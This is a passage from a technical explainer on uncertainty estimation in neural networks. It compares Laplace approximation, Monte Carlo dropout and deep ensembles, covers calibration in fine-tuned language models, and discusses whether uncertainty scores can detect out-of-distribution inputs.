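The theorem covers only two labels. With ten labels, using a Gaussian over only the last layer did not always prevent high confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits still had 99.9% confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000. One method that used a Gaussian over all the layers reduced this to 56%.

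*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same three researchers, traces the remaining overconfidence to how fast the variance of the log-odds grows. This variance grows with the square of the distance, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. To fix this, the paper adds a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance and is negligible near the data.

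In the one-feature example with a weight variance of 1, this could mean adding $x^3/3$ to the variance of the log-odds. Confidence is then 83% at $x = 1$, 82% at $x = 10$, 63% at $x = 100$ and 54% at $x = 1{,}000$. The researchers proved that this addition makes the probabilities of all labels equal in the limit, for any number of labels.

### Three ways to approximate the average

The formula for $z$ requires a covariance matrix, which an ordinary network does not provide. The Laplace approximation is one way to calculate it. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles avoid the need for this matrix by averaging the predictions of several networks.

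A toy classifier shows how much these methods can differ on the same evidence. It calculates the log-odds of a collapsed lung as $w_a a + w_b b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two visual patterns. Pattern $a$ appeared with strength 1 in 100 training images, 88 of which showed a collapsed lung. Pattern $b$ appeared with strength 1 in only one image, which also showed a collapsed lung. The patterns never appeared together. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 16.

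Ordinary training gives the two weights almost the same value, 1.98 and 1.97. A new image that shows either pattern with strength 2 therefore gets 98% confidence, although one weight rests on 100 images and the other on one. This classifier is small enough to calculate the posterior predictive distribution numerically, which makes it possible to check each approximation:

| Method | Image with pattern $a$ (100 examples) | Image with pattern $b$ (1 example) |
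|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98% | 98% |
| Exact average | 98% | 85% |
| Laplace approximation | 98% | 77% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20% rate | 89% | 89% |
| Deep ensemble | 98% | 98% |

**The Laplace approximation** starts from the trained weights and measures how sharply the logarithm of the posterior curves around them. A sharp peak means that the data determine the weights well. The covariance of the Gaussian is the inverse of this curvature:

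$\Sigma = \left(-\nabla^2 \log p(w \mid D)\right)^{-1}$

In the toy classifier, each image that shows a pattern adds about 0.11 to the curvature for that pattern's weight, and the prior adds 1/16. The variance is therefore 0.09 for $w_a$ and 5.9 for $w_b$, and the formula for $z$ gives 98% and 77%. The 77% figure is too low because the true posterior for $w_b$ is lopsided. One positive image makes large negative weights very unlikely but leaves large positive ones plausible, and a Gaussian cannot represent this difference because it is symmetric.

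Engineers can add the Laplace approximation to a finished network without retraining it. In Kristiadi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the last-layer version took 23 seconds to fit. Predictions for the whole test set then took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds without the approximation. An approximation over all layers took 151 seconds to make predictions for the same test set.

The full curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with 10 million parameters needs 100 trillion entries. Researchers therefore simplify the matrix. Because computing resources were limited, *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) kept only the diagonal for its ImageNet tests, ignoring all relations between parameters.

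The method also describes only the weights near one trained solution. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) calls it a pragmatic local estimate, not a faithful description of all plausible weights.

Even near the trained weights, the Gaussian can have the wrong shape. Suppose a network's output depends only on the product of two weights, which are both 1 after training. Weights of 2 and 0.5 give the same output, so the weights that fit the data equally well lie along a curve. A Gaussian spreads along a straight line and may include weights of 1.9 and 0.1, whose product is 0.19. Networks sampled from it can therefore fit the training data badly. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, attributes the method's known underfitting to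 this kind of mismatch. Replacing the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights avoids the problem, and Kristiadi and colleagues did this for their theorem about all layers.

**Monte Carlo dropout** averages several runs of one network, with a different random set of units switched off in each run. Many networks already train with dropout, so engineers only have to leave it on when the network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this amounts to averaging over an approximate posterior.

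Suppose dropout switches off each pattern in the toy classifier 20% of the time and scales the remaining signal up by 1/0.8 to compensate. When the only visible pattern is on, confidence is 99%, and when it is off, confidence is 50%. Average confidence is 89% whether the pattern appeared in 100 training images or in one, because the spread depends on the weights and the dropout rate. In a real network, training with dropout also shapes the weights, so better-supported patterns may survive the loss of a few units. But an engineer still chooses the dropout rate, which Gillis and Trappenberg point out controls both the strength of regularisation in training and the amount of uncertainty afterwards.

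The method needs no additional networks, but each prediction takes several runs. *Evidential Transformation Network* used 20.

**Deep ensembles** average several networks trained separately from different random starting points. The toy classifier has only one best setting, so every member would end up with the same weights and the ensemble would be no better than a single network, but deep networks have many good settings. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, they usually end up in separate regions of parameter space when started from different points, with settings that fit the data badly in between. The Laplace approximation and dropout stay within one such region, which is the usual explanation for why ensembles tend to do better.

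Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble is Bayesian. It gives its members equal weight, whatever their posterior probability, and there is no guarantee that they represent the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov argue that it still approximates the integral well because its members come from several distinct regions. An ensemble of five models, a common size, takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single model, and five times as much storage.

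### How the methods compare in tests

In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rated deep ensembles high for both out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and calibration, and Monte Carlo dropout medium for both. They rated the last-layer Laplace approximation low for OOD detection and medium for calibration. These ratings are only a rough guide because they summarise studies that used different networks and data. Gillis and Trappenberg also note that ensembles' advantage shrinks once engineers calibrate the individual members, and that much of the advantage comes from the ensembles' extra training.

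*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared the methods by training the same type of network on CIFAR-10 and testing it on ordinary photographs, heavily corrupted ones and house numbers. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection, and dropout did better than a single network. But averaging did not keep dropout calibrated, as its calibration error rose from 2 points on ordinary photographs to 25 on corrupted ones, while its accuracy fell from 94% to 58%.

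The ranking is less stable when training data are scarce. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained small networks to predict numbers, using 50 random training sets of each size. They scored the whole predicted distribution, which rewards both accuracy and an appropriate spread, and calculated the probability that dropout was truly better than ensembles:

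| Data | Training examples | Probability that dropout is better |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 30 | 1% |
| Artificial | 50 | 100% |
| Energy efficiency | 50 | 100% |
| Energy efficiency | 200 | 2% |
| Strength of concrete | 200 | 45% |

A hospital with 200 labelled cases of a rare disease therefore could not rely on a ranking from CIFAR-10. Even with plenty of data, the best method can depend on the measure. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on networks that detected an irregular heartbeat or estimated blood pressure from the signals of optical pulse sensors, which many smartwatches contain. No method was best throughout, and the ranking changed with the task, how uncertainty was expressed, and whether the researchers measured reliability over all cases or within smaller groups.

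### Large language models

Training even one large language model is expensive, so researchers usually start from a trained model and apply Bayesian methods only to its fine-tuning. A common fine-tuning technique, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices called adapters.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on a set of science questions. They then tested it on similar questions and on four less familiar subjects: computer science, engineering, law and health. The calibration errors for the unfamiliar subjects below are averages over all four. The researchers measured the running times on a different set of questions:

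| Method | Calibration error, familiar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar subjects | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.8 points | 35.5 points | 1× |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.8 points | 35.0 points | 4× |
| Average of three checkpoints from one training run | 4.7 points | 30.7 points | 3× |
| Laplace, last layer | 5.4 points | 34.3 points | 1.9× |
| Laplace, all adapters | 3.5 points | 17.2 points | 4.4× |
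| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 points | 15.2 points | 2.8× |

The last-layer Laplace approximation nearly halved the calibration error on familiar questions but made almost no difference on unfamiliar subjects. Being Bayesian "just a bit" was not enough here. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns confidence in the limit of infinite distance. Applying the approximation over all adapters halved the error on unfamiliar subjects, but temperature scaling, which involves no posterior, did almost as well, with an error of 18.2 points.

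Lin and colleagues' method, Bayesian-LoRA, learns a distribution over the adapters during training instead of adding one afterwards. It had the lowest average error on the unfamiliar subjects, but at 15 points it was still far from calibrated. The method also improved calibration on mathematics problems in models with 14 and 30 billion parameters. In the larger model, it reduced the error from 9.0 points to 6.3, while the Laplace approximation reduced it to 7.1.

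Lin and colleagues give no calibration results for deep ensembles. They report only that a three-member ensemble needs about three times the training time, memory and running time of a single model.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, did study ensembles of separately trained language models, and asked how much of the models' ignorance their disagreement reveals. They began with the models' average loss in predicting the next token. Some loss would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The rest is epistemic, provided that the model is calibrated, and an ensemble divides it into two parts:

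- **The visible part** is the amount by which averaging the members' predictions reduces the loss. It is large when the members disagree.
- **The invisible part** is the avoidable loss that remains after averaging. It includes errors that all members share.

For example, if a perfect model would have a loss of 1.0, the ensemble's members average 1.5 and the ensemble itself has a loss of 1.4, then disagreement between the members accounts for only 0.1 of their 0.5 excess loss. The other 0.4 comes from errors they share. Shared errors often arise because no parameter setting of a network of that size can represent the right answer. The posterior covers only parameter settings of the chosen network, so it cannot include this kind of uncertainty, and the entropy split would count it as aleatoric.

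Across several families of models tested on recent web text, disagreement shrank slowly with model size. The fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by roughly 17% to 37%. The part of the models' ignorance that disagreement does not reveal shrank faster, by about 32% to 53%, so the share that disagreement reveals grew. The exact size of that share is uncertain because nobody knows the loss of a perfect model. In most comparisons, a single larger model still predicted text better than an ensemble with the same total budget, although the gap narrowed with size.

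Disagreement also depends on how separately the members are trained. To save computation, engineers can train one model part of the way, then branch it into several copies that see the remaining data in different orders. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments on small models that predict text character by character, branching halfway through training removed about 63% of the disagreement found between fully separate models. Rewarding the members for disagreeing did not help much, because it made each of them less accurate.

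LoRA adapters preserve even less of the disagreement between separately trained models than full copies do. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on a model that had completed five eighths of its training, and the adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as full copies branched at the same point. The fitted curve implies that those copies had kept only about 30% of the disagreement between separate models, so the adapters kept roughly 8% to 15%. A posterior over adapters, such as the ones Lin and colleagues tested, has the same limitation because it represents uncertainty about the fine-tuning but treats everything the model learned before that as certain.

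## Does high uncertainty show that an input is out of distribution?

Engineers often flag an input as out-of-distribution when a network's uncertainty is high, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that uncertainty is the wrong quantity for this purpose. Uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels, not whether the input belongs to any of them, and a classifier trained only on familiar examples is not trained to judge the latter. The objection applies whatever method produces the uncertainty, including Bayesian averaging, which lowers confidence where plausible networks' predictions differ.

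### Ambiguous familiar images and clear-cut novel ones

Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it photographs of dogs. It confidently labelled many of the dogs "truck", and its confidence on dogs was distributed almost exactly as it was on trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate dogs from trucks. The dogs apparently shared some features that distinguish trucks from cars, and the training task did not require the network to represent fur or legs.

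Detectors that use a network's internal features have a similar problem. One common detector, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary in each direction. A larger network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified these with 95% accuracy but computed almost the same features for dogs as for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than chance.

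Familiar images can also produce high uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show several of the 1,000 categories at once, such as a desk with a keyboard and a monitor, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of things outside the 1,000 categories. Uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifiers were unsure about images in both groups, so a high score alone doesn't show whether an image is ambiguous or out of distribution.

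The researchers also tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, on photographs of plants and animals, and on close-ups of textures. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Three other scores calculated from the logits each accepted more than 60% on average. The largest model, trained on internet-scale data, still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD. On striped textures, the scores were no better than chance.

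The text experiment used BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The scores failed to flag 83–88% of sentence pairs based on questions about Wikipedia articles, and 95–96% of pairs based on image captions. The caption result is less worrying than it looks because that collection uses the same three labels, so most users would want the model to answer if it labels the captions correctly.

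### More familiar data, less epistemic uncertainty

These scores mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but Li and colleagues argue that even the epistemic part alone would not reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. As familiar data accumulate, the posterior over the parameters narrows, and with infinite data epistemic uncertainty would vanish for every input. If low epistemic uncertainty meant that an input was familiar, every input would then count as familiar, however much it differed from the training data.

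The two estate agents fitted the same price line, the first to 10 sales and the second to 1,000. A house 200 square metres larger than average is equally unusual for both, but the error from the uncertain slope is about $158,000 for the first agent and $15,800 for the second. Prices also scatter around the line by $50,000. With both sources combined, the first agent's total uncertainty is 2.8 times as large for this house as for one 40 square metres larger than average. The second agent's is only 1.05 times as large, so it hardly distinguishes the unusual house from the more ordinary one.

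Li and colleagues saw a similar decline in a network. They took features from an ImageNet classifier and trained a new last layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the posterior over that layer's weights with the last-layer Laplace method that Kristiadi and colleagues had studied. As they added training examples, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until it was about as good as with a single setting of the weights.

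The argument is weaker against a score that uses only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. For both agents, the error from the slope is five times as large for the very unusual house as for the other one, so this score still ranks the very unusual house higher, and AUROC depends only on ranking. The argument also assumes that familiar data eventually determine every parameter, which is true of a small last layer on fixed features but not of every model. In a Gaussian process with the kernel $e^{-|x-x'|}$, the variance at a distance of 2 beyond the outermost training example is 0.98, whether the model has one noise-free example or a million.

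### How much an ensemble can disagree

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, make a further objection, which concerns the number of networks in an ensemble. Suppose $M$ networks each give a probability to label $y$, and $p_{max}(y)$ is the highest of these. The average $p(y)$ cannot exceed the highest value. It also cannot be less than the highest value divided by $M$, because the other probabilities are at least zero:

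$p_{max}(y)/M \leq p(y) \leq p_{max}(y)$

Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the labels, weighted by $p(y)$, gives limits on the entropy of the averaged prediction:

$-E[\ln p_{max}(y)] \leq H \leq -E[\ln p_{max}(y)] + \ln M$

The limits are always $\ln M$ apart for $M$ networks, which is 1.61 nats for five. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter limit on the epistemic part, the mutual information, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of networks or labels, whichever is smaller. For a classifier with the labels "collapsed lung", "fluid" and "normal", disagreement can contribute at most $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, even with 100 networks.

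An ensemble of three networks reaches this maximum when each is certain of a different label, so an even stranger input cannot get a higher score. The score can still be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it can rank them above familiar ones despite having a maximum. Aldomà and colleagues also describe a more serious failure, in which all the networks confidently make the same error, so there is no disagreement to reveal it.

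The size of the ensemble also matters when the networks are almost certain. Suppose five networks have an average confidence of 98% in one of two labels. Four of them might give it 100% and the fifth 90%. The entropy of the average is then 0.098 nats, of which 0.065 counts as aleatoric and 0.033 as epistemic. Christensen and colleagues proved that, with two labels, five predictions with this average cannot have a larger epistemic part. Under the standard split, at most about a third of the uncertainty can therefore be attributed to the model's limited knowledge. With 50 networks, all of it could be, because 49 could be certain of one label and the last certain of the other.

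Large networks are often this confident. When Christensen and colleagues enlarged the networks in their ensembles from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of the uncertainty fell to about 20%. But the ensembles got better at detecting withheld categories, so a smaller epistemic share doesn't by itself make detection worse.

Aldomà and colleagues tested an ensemble of five small networks trained on CIFAR-10, using a test set of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The house numbers were concentrated among the images with high entropy, but many CIFAR-10 photographs had high entropy too, so rejecting the uncertain images would also reject many valid ones. Epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher on the house numbers. When the researchers raised the share of house numbers in the test set, average epistemic uncertainty at a given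 level of aleatoric uncertainty fell, although one would expect it to rise if it detected unfamiliar inputs.

The networks were only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, which helps explain why so many familiar photographs had high uncertainty. With Kristiadi and colleagues' much better classifier, ordinary confidence separated the same two kinds of image well. The experiment shows that disagreement can fail even on images that look nothing like the training data, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with good classifiers.

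### Do the two estimates measure different things?

In the same experiment, images with higher aleatoric uncertainty also tended to have higher epistemic uncertainty. Aldomà and colleagues then swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in the training data. Average aleatoric uncertainty rose and average epistemic uncertainty barely changed, as it should, but the two were still positively correlated across images.

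The same pattern appears in larger benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy split to 12 methods on ImageNet, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. For every method, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, where 1 means that they put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. Some correlation is unavoidable on ImageNet because ambiguous kinds of image are also rarer there, so the model should know less about them. They estimated that this accounts for a correlation of no more than 0.45.

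Others dispute that a high correlation shows failure. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024), the researchers prove that if the two true uncertainties are correlated, then good estimates of them must be correlated as well. They propose changing one source of uncertainty at a time:

- **Training on more data** should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one alone. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimates rose instead.
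- **Shuffling some of the labels** should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic one alone. With the entropy split, the epistemic estimate stayed fairly constant.

A deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet gave epistemic estimates that passed both tests, but its aleatoric estimates changed with the amount of data. This is evidence that an ensemble can measure epistemic uncertainty separately from aleatoric uncertainty, even though the two estimates are correlated across images.

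The correlation between the true uncertainties depends on the data. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took the inputs from 13 real data tables and generated the outcomes themselves, so they could calculate the correct uncertainties. The true aleatoric uncertainty and the true spread of plausible functions had an average correlation of 0.42, while a deep ensemble's estimates of them had a correlation of 0.36. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, used CIFAR-10 photographs each labelled by about 50 people, and treated the spread of these labels as the truth. There, the correlation between ambiguity and the model's avoidable error was 0.87, so a high correlation between estimates could be accurate.

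Direct tests of detection also give mixed results. Christensen and colleagues withheld three categories from training and found that aleatoric uncertainty often detected them better than epistemic uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) reports that epistemic uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar objects in laser scans better than the entropy of the prediction did. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty and found that mutual information was the most reliable detector, but cautions that this ranking can depend on the kind of shift. Uncertainty estimates therefore contain some information about novelty, but how much depends on the model and the kind of novel input.

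### Adding the probability of the input

Aldomà and colleagues propose to measure a third kind of uncertainty, which they call domain uncertainty. It concerns how probable the input itself is under the distribution that produced the training data, written $p(x \mid D)$. Multiplying it by the classifier's prediction gives the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

$p(x, y \mid D) = p(x \mid D)\,p(y \mid x, D)$

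A classifier might give a knee X-ray a 98% probability of "collapsed lung", but a good model of chest X-rays would give the image itself a very low probability, so the product of the two probabilities would also be low.

To estimate how much this could help, the researchers drew risk–coverage curves for their mixture of photographs and house numbers. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate on those. Each curve shows the risk at every level of coverage as the system rejects the images with the worst scores first. In a set of 1,000 test images, the networks would label about 544 of the 800 photographs correctly and all 200 house numbers incorrectly. If the system answers everything, the risk is 46%. If it rejects only the 200 house numbers, coverage falls to 80% and risk to 32%.

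Ranking the images by epistemic uncertainty gave the worst curve. Aleatoric uncertainty and softmax confidence did better, and multiplying confidence by the probability of the input did much better than either. But for this last curve, the researchers supplied the true input probability, which no working system would have. The result shows how much a perfect model of the inputs could help this ensemble, but it does not show whether anyone can build a good enough one.

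A low joint probability also does not show whether the input is unlikely or the label is uncertain. Halving either the probability of the input or the confidence in the label halves the joint probability, although an unlikely input might need to go to an engineer and an uncertain label to another radiologist. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and the difficulty of modelling images accurately.

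### Improbable inputs can still be familiar

Even a perfect model of the familiar inputs doesn't give the probability that an input is novel. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is novel are

$\frac{P(\text{novel} \mid x)}{P(\text{known} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{novel})}{p(x \mid \text{known})} \times \frac{P(\text{novel})}{P(\text{known})}$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, and $p(x \mid \text{known})$ is only its denominator. Paplhám and colleagues point out that, for any given rate of false alarms, ranking inputs by this ratio catches at least as many novel inputs as ranking them by any other score.

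Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with one-dimensional data. The known data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the novel data follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The likelihood ratio is then $e^{2x-2}$:

| Input | Density under the known distribution | Density under the novel distribution | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 2$ | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 |
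| $x = -2$ | 0.054 | 0.00013 | 0.0025 |

The inputs $x = 2$ and $x = -2$ are equally probable under the known distribution, so a perfect model of that distribution gives them the same score. But if one input in ten is novel, the probability of novelty is 45% at $x = 2$ and 0.03% at $x = -2$.

Using the known density as a detector gives an AUROC of 86% in this example, while the likelihood ratio gives 92%. But a very bad model of the known data can do as well as the ratio. If an engineer wrongly sets the mean of the known distribution to −10, the modelled density falls steadily as $x$ increases through the range of the data, so ranking inputs from high to low density puts them in the same order as the likelihood ratio does. Li and colleagues conclude that modelling the known data well and detecting novel data are different goals.

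However, the density of the known data is a reasonable hedge when nobody knows what the novel inputs will look like. If the novel data in the example had a mean of −2 instead, the correct density for the known data would still have an AUROC of 86%, while the bad model's would be 8%, far worse than chance. The density of the known data also gives the same ranking as the likelihood ratio if novel inputs are spread evenly over all possible values.

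Whether inputs are "spread evenly" depends on how we describe them. Suppose square tiles have sides spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, so that every length has a density of 1. If we describe the same tiles by their area, a tile with a side of 0.1 metres has a density of 5 and one with a side of 0.9 metres has a density of 0.56. The large tile now looks much less probable than the small one, although the tiles are the same. A likelihood ratio between two distributions doesn't change, because the new description multiplies both densities at a given input by the same factor.

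Wizgall and colleagues found a similar gap with real measurements of wine. They trained 17 models on white wines and used the models' epistemic uncertainty to detect red ones. The best model had an AUROC of 98%, but so did the simple Mahalanobis distance to the training data. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at matched distances, the best score fell to 67%. The measurements still distinguished the matched wines, because a classifier trained on both colours separated them with an AUROC of 95%, but the 17 models had no information about red wine.

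### Learning what "other" looks like

A developer could supply this information by adding an "other" label and training on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In a hospital, a label like this would help with the kinds of unfamiliar scan that the engineers had thought to collect.

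### Generative models that find novel images probable

Researchers calculate $p(x)$ for an image by training a generative model, which learns the distribution of the images themselves. Aldomà and colleagues cite a finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that such models can give unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. Aldomà and colleagues also cite related work suggesting that this happens because simple images tend to get high probabilities, and because the raw probability depends on both small-scale image statistics and what the image shows.

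An image can also have high probability density without being typical. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with an independent random value that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The image with the highest density has the value 0 at every pixel, which makes it a uniform grey. But the length of a randomly drawn image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, is almost always close to 100, and the grey image has a length of 0. A detector that flags images with low density would accept the grey image as the most familiar.

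Testing for a typical length would catch this image, but Li and colleagues argue that the choice of length is arbitrary. The average pixel value of a random image is close to 0, so the grey image would pass a test based on that average. The level of detail is also a choice. If a training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, divided evenly among 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures these frequencies would make every dog look more novel than any cat, which is useless for detecting other animals.

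Improving the generative model doesn't reliably improve detection of out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues trained models of different sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. As the models fitted the faces better, detection improved and then got worse. They also tested a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, trained on ImageNet. It detected photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on textures. When the researchers added noise to the texture images, the model often restored them accurately, even though it had never trained on them.

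A useful model of the inputs may still be possible despite these failures. Aldomà and colleagues point to work that estimates density in a learned feature space, where distances correspond better to what an image shows. But using a classifier's features would bring back the problem of the dogs and cats, so the features would have to come from broader training.

### What large-scale pretraining changes

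Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on large and varied data generally improves detection. A network that has learned to distinguish thousands of things is more likely to represent the differences between a dog and a truck, even if its final task involves only vehicles.

They measured the extent of this by training a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using a network's features. No other method that uses only those features is likely to do much better, because this classifier was trained with the correct labels. Even with the largest network, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. The researchers treat this as an error that no detector could remove, but an AUROC near 95% would be good enough for many purposes.

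The larger obstacle is that existing methods do not get close to this limit. Most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty and add noise to the distances. In tests on four networks, keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But finding these directions required the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other collections.

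Pretraining can also make a benchmark easier if it includes the images that are meant to be unfamiliar. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that developers often use for pretraining. Li and colleagues tested 54 models and found that those pretrained on this collection were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, even when their accuracy on ImageNet was about the same as that of other models. A hospital can't assume that a model was pretrained on its unfamiliar scans.

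In theory, a program that sees only familiar examples can learn to detect unfamiliar ones under some conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that it is not enough for the two kinds of input never to overlap, because they could still lie arbitrarily close together. If a known minimum distance separates them, however, the program can accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject all others. With enough examples, this method accepts nearly all familiar inputs and no unfamiliar ones.

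The number of examples needed may be very large, and it has no fixed limit unless the familiar inputs lie within a bounded region. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data have helpful properties like this separation. Gutbrod and colleagues' medical benchmarks show that the separation can be small.

### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Most users care about novelty because it makes a wrong answer more likely, so they could instead use a detector that finds wrong answers directly. *TrustLoRA* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025) argues that a reliable model should accept inputs that it classifies correctly, even if they look different from the training data, and reject only those that it misclassifies or that belong to new classes. By this standard, a model should accept a scan from an unfamiliar machine if it labels the scan correctly.

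Li and colleagues similarly point out that developers normally design a classifier to give the same prediction despite covariate shifts, and that training it to be uncertain about anything unusual works against this aim. In one of their experiments, training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about images from other categories improved the detection of most kinds of new class but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes shown in a different style.

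Some of the evidence against using uncertainty to detect novel inputs matters less if the goal is to find errors. An ambiguous ImageNet photograph is a false alarm for a novelty detector, but someone looking for likely mistakes would want to see it. The AUROC of 60% for separating such photographs from novel ones is therefore less of a problem, because a person should check both. Confident mistakes are still a problem for either goal. If a model labels a dog "truck" with high confidence, the input is novel and the label is wrong, but a confidence score will not flag it.

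In the mixture of 800 CIFAR-10 photographs and 200 house numbers, a perfect novelty detector would reject all the house numbers but keep 256 mislabelled photographs. A perfect error detector would also reject those photographs, for a total of 456 mistakes. Many errors can therefore occur on familiar inputs, especially when the classifier is weak.

A method may be good at detecting OOD inputs but poor at finding errors, or the reverse. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection were generally worse at finding errors. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 photographs by how well each one's epistemic estimate identified regret, the error that the best possible predictor would have avoided, and then ranked them again by OOD detection. The correlation between the two rankings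 was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled CIFAR-10 and 0.04 when they did not, so how well a method detected OOD inputs barely predicted how well it found avoidable errors.

That result varies with the data. On a collection of faces whose ages people had guessed, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. The ranking by regret correlated much more strongly with a ranking by how well each method found all likely errors, avoidable or not (0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on the faces). But regret was measured only on familiar images, where a correct label exists. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers still mostly evaluate familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, and calls for tests that combine them, since a system in use receives both.

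## What if no single probability distribution is justified?

Bayesian uncertainty depends on both the data and the prior, and far from the data it depends mostly on the prior. In the Gaussian process example, a smoother kernel cut the variance from 0.98 to 0.36 at the same distance from the data, and the data were not enough to determine which kernel was right.

### Uncertainty that depends on the prior

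In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) give a thought experiment in which a correct Bayesian calculation cannot detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose only two functions are possible, $g$ and $h$, and their values differ at every input. Once the data rule out $h$, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input, including those unlike anything in the training data.

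Uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs only if the prior includes functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere. A Gaussian process with the kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ is such a prior. Training examples reduce its variance only near themselves, so the size of the reduction is a rough estimate of how densely the training data cover an area.

A ReLU network has a different kernel. An infinitely wide network with suitable priors on its weights is a Gaussian process, so researchers can calculate its posterior exactly and rule out approximation errors. For ReLU networks, the variance differs between inputs even without any data, and the researchers found no simple relation between the kernel and distance. In a problem with two features, the resulting uncertainty was less suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, and finite networks behaved similarly.

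In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) extended the work to pictures of handwritten digits. An infinitely wide ReLU network was much more uncertain about one familiar digit than about one picture of clothing. The researchers picked the digit with the highest uncertainty and the piece of clothing with the lowest, so the example shows that the two groups overlap in uncertainty, but not by how much.

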